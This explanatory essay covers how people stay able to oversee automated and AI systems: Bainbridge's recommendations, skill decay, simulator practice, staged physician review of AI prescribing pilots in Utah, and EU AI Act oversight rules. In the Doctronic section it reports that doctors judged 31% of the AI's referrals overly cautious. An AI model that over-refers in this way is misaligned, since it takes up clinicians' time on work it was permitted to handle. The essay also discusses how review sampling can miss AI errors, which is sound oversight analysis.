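The evidence supports a modest version of the lumberjack hypothesis. In laboratory tasks, more automation usually improves routine performance and often makes people slower or less accurate when it fails, especially if it had been choosing actions for them. One experiment with eight crews found no such effect, but that isn't enough to dismiss the laboratory results. Still, it would be unreasonable to assume that every increase in automation makes professionals respond worse, since the few tests in realistic conditions don't show that.

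Crashes such as Air France 447 can't settle the question either, because a list of accidents doesn't show how many others the automation prevented.

A workplace could estimate both parts of expected harm, the failure rate and the chance of a bad response, but not from its accident record alone. With four failures a year and a 30% chance of a bad response to each, about one year in four would pass without any bad outcome. Estimating that 30% to within ten percentage points would take roughly 80 failures, or 20 years. The workplace would have to count failures from its logs and measure responses by staging failures in a simulator. The staged failures would need to include wrong advice, false readings and sudden shutdowns, and some would have to come when the crew wasn't expecting a test.

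## Ways to keep people able to intervene, or to stop depending on them

If a plant's operators respond badly to 30% of failures, its managers can try to lower that figure or stop relying on operators for some failures. Bainbridge suggested choosing according to how much time there is to respond to a failure.

### Machines that stop themselves

If a process is simple and cheap to shut down, Bainbridge recommends that the machine do it automatically. Some processes can't just stop. An aircraft in the air, for example, has to be stabilised instead. The time available then determines who should respond:

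| Time available | Who responds | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Several minutes | The operator, after working out what is happening | A process that can safely wait that long |
| Less than that, but more than a few seconds | The operator, using well-rehearsed actions to buy time, with automation doing whatever the operator has no time for | Frequent practice on a realistic simulator |
| A few seconds | Automation alone | A reliable automatic response, whatever it costs |

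Bainbridge advises against building a process if its fastest failures would have unacceptable consequences and nobody can build a reliable response to them.

By this rule, Uber's test car in Tempe should have braked by itself, because it detected the emergency too late for a supervisor to help.

Automatic shutdown reduces the number of urgent takeovers. Someone still has to find the fault and restart the machine, but they can do so without time pressure, and Bainbridge notes that people solve problems much better that way. The main drawback is lost work whenever the machine stops needlessly. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if a driverless taxi halts in a fast lane.

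Bainbridge also wants automatic systems to fail obviously. When a machine's performance declines gradually, the failure is hard for whoever is watching to notice, although engineers often count gradual decline under strain as a strength in people. In the reactor with the clogging pipe, the controller could sound an alarm when it opens the valve unusually far, instead of waiting for the temperature to leave its normal range. This adds interventions, some of them needless, but the operator learns about the clog with minutes instead of seconds to deal with it.

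Alarms and screens can fail too. Bainbridge suggests alarms that monitor other alarms, and direct wiring for the most important readings so that operators can still see them if the computer fails. If operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, it must decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. These recommendations rest mostly on engineering reasoning rather than experiments, though automating the fastest responses hardly needs experimental support, since nobody can diagnose a fault in two seconds.

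### Practice that the job no longer provides

Many failures leave time for a person to respond, if they are in practice. Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift. Where that is impractical, they need a simulator. A very basic one can teach them how a process behaves, and still pictures of a control panel are enough for faults that produce a steady pattern of readings. Operators need a moving simulation to learn faults that develop over time, and a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions.

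No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general strategies, partly through exercises in which only the trainer knows what is wrong. Written procedures can't cover every case either, so she finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then count on them to supply intelligence.

At first, aviation regulators only encouraged hand-flying practice. Gan and Gan recount that in 2013 the FAA, citing a rise in manual handling errors, urged airlines to include hand-flying in regular flights and training. In 2016, government auditors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient at it, and could not easily find out how often they did it. The FAA therefore couldn't tell whether its guidance had worked.

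Other US rules set minimum amounts of practice. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Each year, reactor operators also rehearse specified abnormal events and take an operating test.

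If flying skills fade at the average rate for skills that involve movement, 90 days without practice lowers performance by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the interval for pilots seems reasonable. But takeoffs and landings mainly exercise hand-flying, and Casner and colleagues found that pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly sound. The rule doesn't make pilots practise navigating without the flight computer or diagnosing false readings, which they found much harder. The reactor rules are better because the rehearsals and the test cover what operators must do when the plant stops running itself. The required hours alone are weak evidence of that ability, since an operator can spend a whole shift just watching.

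Some direct evidence supports regular practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted performance on a hand-flown approach more strongly than total experience did. Pilots who fly more may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a long career doesn't make up for a lack of recent practice.

Having people practise on real work deliberately increases the number of interventions and may harm customers. In the colonoscopy trial described earlier, doctors found adenomas in about 14 more of every 100 patients when they had software. If a hospital switched the software off for one examination in ten to keep its doctors in practice, they would miss adenomas in about 1.4 more of every 100 patients. Doctors could practise on recorded examinations without this risk, but the research on skill decay suggests that the skill may not carry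 over fully to real ones.

### How much skill an organisation would choose to keep

An organisation may let practice lapse even if nobody there is careless, and Gan and Gan's model of staff and an automated checker helps explain why. The model covers one kind of error and fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. The square of detection sensitivity, d′², is the sum of contributions from staff skill, the checker and basic evidence that anyone can use. Staff lose 15% of their skill each period. Practice and training restore it, but both cost money and take effect a period later. The checker is out of action a fifth of the time, in outages that last about eight periods on average. The organisation knows all of this and bears the full cost of every missed error.

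By our calculation, when staff have little training, one more unit of skill raises detection by about ten percentage points while the weakest checker is working, but by only 0.2 points with the strongest, which already catches almost everything. It would add about 16 points during an outage, but outages are too rare to justify the practice. The organisation therefore keeps all of its routine practice when it uses the weakest checker, 31% with an intermediate one and none with the strongest. Without practice, its staff catch few errors when the strongest checker first fails.

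An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, staff catch 50% of errors at the start of an outage if the organisation bears all the harm, but only 23% if it bears 30%.

The main result depends on skill and software being substitutes. Some tools make experts more valuable, for example by producing output that only an expert can interpret, and an organisation with such a tool would have good reason to keep its experts in practice. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has stopped working, so it doesn't cover a checker that fails silently.

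Retraining that starts when an outage begins comes too late for the first decisions. Suppose staff need one unit of skill throughout the outage, lose 10% of their skill each period, and don't benefit from new training until four periods after the outage begins. To still have one unit at the last decision before the training helps, three periods in, they must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37 units.

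If the work can wait, staff can hold back more of the cases they are unsure about during an outage. In the model, letting false alarms rise from 5% to 20% raises detection at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6% with the strongest checker, without any extra skill. An organisation that can hold back everything until the checker returns needs no reserve of skill. A clinic that can postpone its examinations can therefore rely less on practice than an airline with aircraft in the air.

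Gan and Gan recommend measuring how much skill staff have left by testing them without the checker on a mixture of sound cases and cases with known errors. A test with 100 of each can distinguish staff who catch half of the errors from staff who catch 90%, but it can't reliably detect the skill lost in a single period. To measure how fast skills fade, an organisation would need larger tests or longer gaps between them.

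### Handing tasks back at intervals

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does while it is running. *Adaptive automation*, a study of distracted drivers, describes systems that return some or all control to an inattentive person, which adds interventions to keep that person involved. It also describes systems that take over work from an overloaded person, which removes interventions.

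Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short period of manual work improves monitoring. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel for three half-hour sessions while an automated system watched the engines. After 40 minutes, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes, then returned it to the automated system. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly did this. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

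All the groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups caught significantly more.

This is a good result for ten minutes, but the experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or how often to repeat the exercise. It is also evidence about attention more than skill. Watching engine gauges for ten minutes may remind someone to check them, but it won't reteach a pilot how to diagnose a false airspeed reading. If people cope worst when automation has been choosing actions for them, it may be more useful to give them back some of the decisions as well as the monitoring.

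Singling out people who monitor poorly is more efficient, because everyone else is left undisturbed. But the researchers could identify the poor monitors only because the simulated automation failed often enough to test them. In a plant with one failure a year, managers would have to stage extra failures, and Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting the system. She mentioned an experiment in which a computer aid made results worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Managers could avoid this loss of trust by staging the failures in a simulator, though operators may pay more attention there than on an ordinary night shift.

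Designers can also use measures of the operator's mental state, such as brain waves, to decide when to adjust the automation. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* cites studies in which people performed better with automation that adapted this way. The experiment by Griffiths and colleagues gives some support for using workload or fatigue as a trigger, because students resolved fewer missed conflicts after either rose.

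It is hard to time a driver's return to control, though, because the driver who most needs to become involved again is also the least ready to take the wheel. Bainbridge notes that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment, and that they must always know which tasks the computer is doing. The Asiana crew didn't know that the computer wasn't controlling their airspeed. People may also resist help when they need it most. In one older study that Bainbridge quotes, they left work to the computer when they had little to do but overrode it much more often when they were busy.

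### Machines that ask for help

A machine can also ask for help only when it is unsure, which reduces interventions if most cases are easy. This doesn't help when the machine is confidently wrong, as when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes. Even if its estimates of its own reliability are accurate, designers have to decide how unsure it should be before it asks. Asking is worthwhile if

chance of a mistake × chance that the person catches it × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

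Suppose a question takes up $5 of a doctor's time, a mistake costs $500, and the doctor would always catch it. The machine should then ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1%. Most of its questions will be needless, since a case with a 2% risk turns out fine 49 times out of 50. If the doctor would catch only half of the mistakes, the threshold rises to 2%. Needless questions can also make the doctor less careful, as seems to happen with approval prompts, which is a reason to set the threshold a little higher still.

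A pilot in Utah, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, provides some real figures. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors reviewed the AI's decisions. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and called 31% of the referrals overly cautious. When the first doctor wanted more information before renewing, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. For every 100 cases, this gives roughly:

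| | Doctors saw no need for a referral | Doctors saw a need for one |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 to 70 | 2 to 6 |
| AI referred the case | 9 | 19 |

If doctors had seen only the referrals, they would have avoided 72 out of 100 reviews but missed two to six cases that deserved a closer look. The sample was small, and the company's own doctors did the reviewing.

One of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more of the cases it had been too cautious about. This could be reasonable if the AI can learn to recognise those cases. But if tuning only makes it refer less often, it will also miss more cases that need a doctor. Nine needless referrals at five minutes each take 45 minutes of a doctor's time, which is worth spending if one of the missed cases could be dangerous.

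A company may want its AI to refer too few cases to doctors, because the company pays for the doctor's time while the patient suffers most of the harm from a mistake. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that companies must treat a referral as a sign that the tool is working correctly, and that the office writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring less. Patients can ask for a human at any point, and pharmacists can send any AI-generated renewal to a doctor. With these rules, the system depends less on the AI recognising its own mistakes.

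### Reducing review in stages

When nobody knows how reliable a machine is, people can review everything it does at first and less as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, then checks a weekly sample.

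The Utah Office of AI Policy describes a somewhat different arrangement. At first, two physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move to later review only if the physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI never misses a rule that should have stopped it. In the last stage, at least 10% of prescriptions are audited monthly rather than weekly.

Either way, the number of prescriptions reviewed limits what the reviewers can learn. The table assumes that they recognise every error they see:

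| Prescriptions reviewed | Chance of seeing an error if 1 in 100 is wrong | Chance of seeing an error if 1 in 1,000 is wrong | Highest plausible error rate if they find none (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 0.6% |

Checking an AI's work on its first 100 patients is enough to reveal frequent mistakes, but checking even 500 would probably miss an error that affects one patient in 1,000.

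The later samples are mainly for detecting whether the AI gets worse. Suppose it issues 200 prescriptions a week, a doctor checks 20 of them, and the error rate jumps from 1% to 5%. If the doctor raises the alarm only after finding two errors in one week's sample, the alarm will take nearly four weeks on average, and the AI will have issued nearly 40 wrong prescriptions by then. Raising the alarm after a single error would be faster, but at the old error rate it would cause a false alarm every five or six weeks. Checking 10% of prescriptions is much more informative for a busy service than for a small one, because it gives a larger sample. If the doctor recognises only half of the errors, checking 20 prescriptions is only as good as checking ten perfectly.

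The reviews also measure agreement, not accuracy. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that, according to Nolla, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. If clinicians saw each recommendation before forming their own judgment, automation bias could have raised that figure.

Larger samples allow stricter tests. In another Utah pilot, an AI from Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions. It requires that doctors agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. By our calculation, an AI that doctors disagree with 2% of the time would have a 44% chance of passing the first test but less than a 1% chance of passing the second. However, doctors review those 1,000 requests only after the prescriptions have gone out.

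A large total can also include little evidence about each kind of case. At first, Doctronic's AI could move on from full review after 250 prescriptions across about 190 drugs, an average of about 1.3 per drug. Utah has since changed the rule to require 250 within each group of medications.

In the Nolla pilot, the limits on what the AI may do probably protect patients more than the sampling does. The AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or severely affected. So a mistake is usually mild, and a doctor can correct it later. Bainbridge's point about available time applies here too, because people can safely review decisions afterwards only if the harm is slow or reversible.

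If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription. This safeguard is sensible, but it could raise the number of reviews tenfold overnight. The company needs enough doctors who are in practice at reviewing, or it must stop issuing prescriptions until it has them.

### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system in a safe state. For systems that identify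 people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These requirements don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

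Article 14 mostly concerns whether people can intervene, not how often or how well they do. A company might provide a clear display, a stop button and a trained overseer, and the overseer might still approve nearly everything. Telling overseers about automation bias is unlikely to prevent this. Gan and Gan cite a review that found the bias affects experts too, and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

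A second overseer adds protection only by catching dangerous cases that the first misses. If each caught 13.6% of dangerous cases, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 25%.

Gan and Gan also point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they can work without it. They suggest borrowing from the reactor rules by requiring a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests on cases with known answers, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. This would cost more than a stop button and a training course, but it would let a regulator see what share of errors the overseers catch instead of only a description of their duties.
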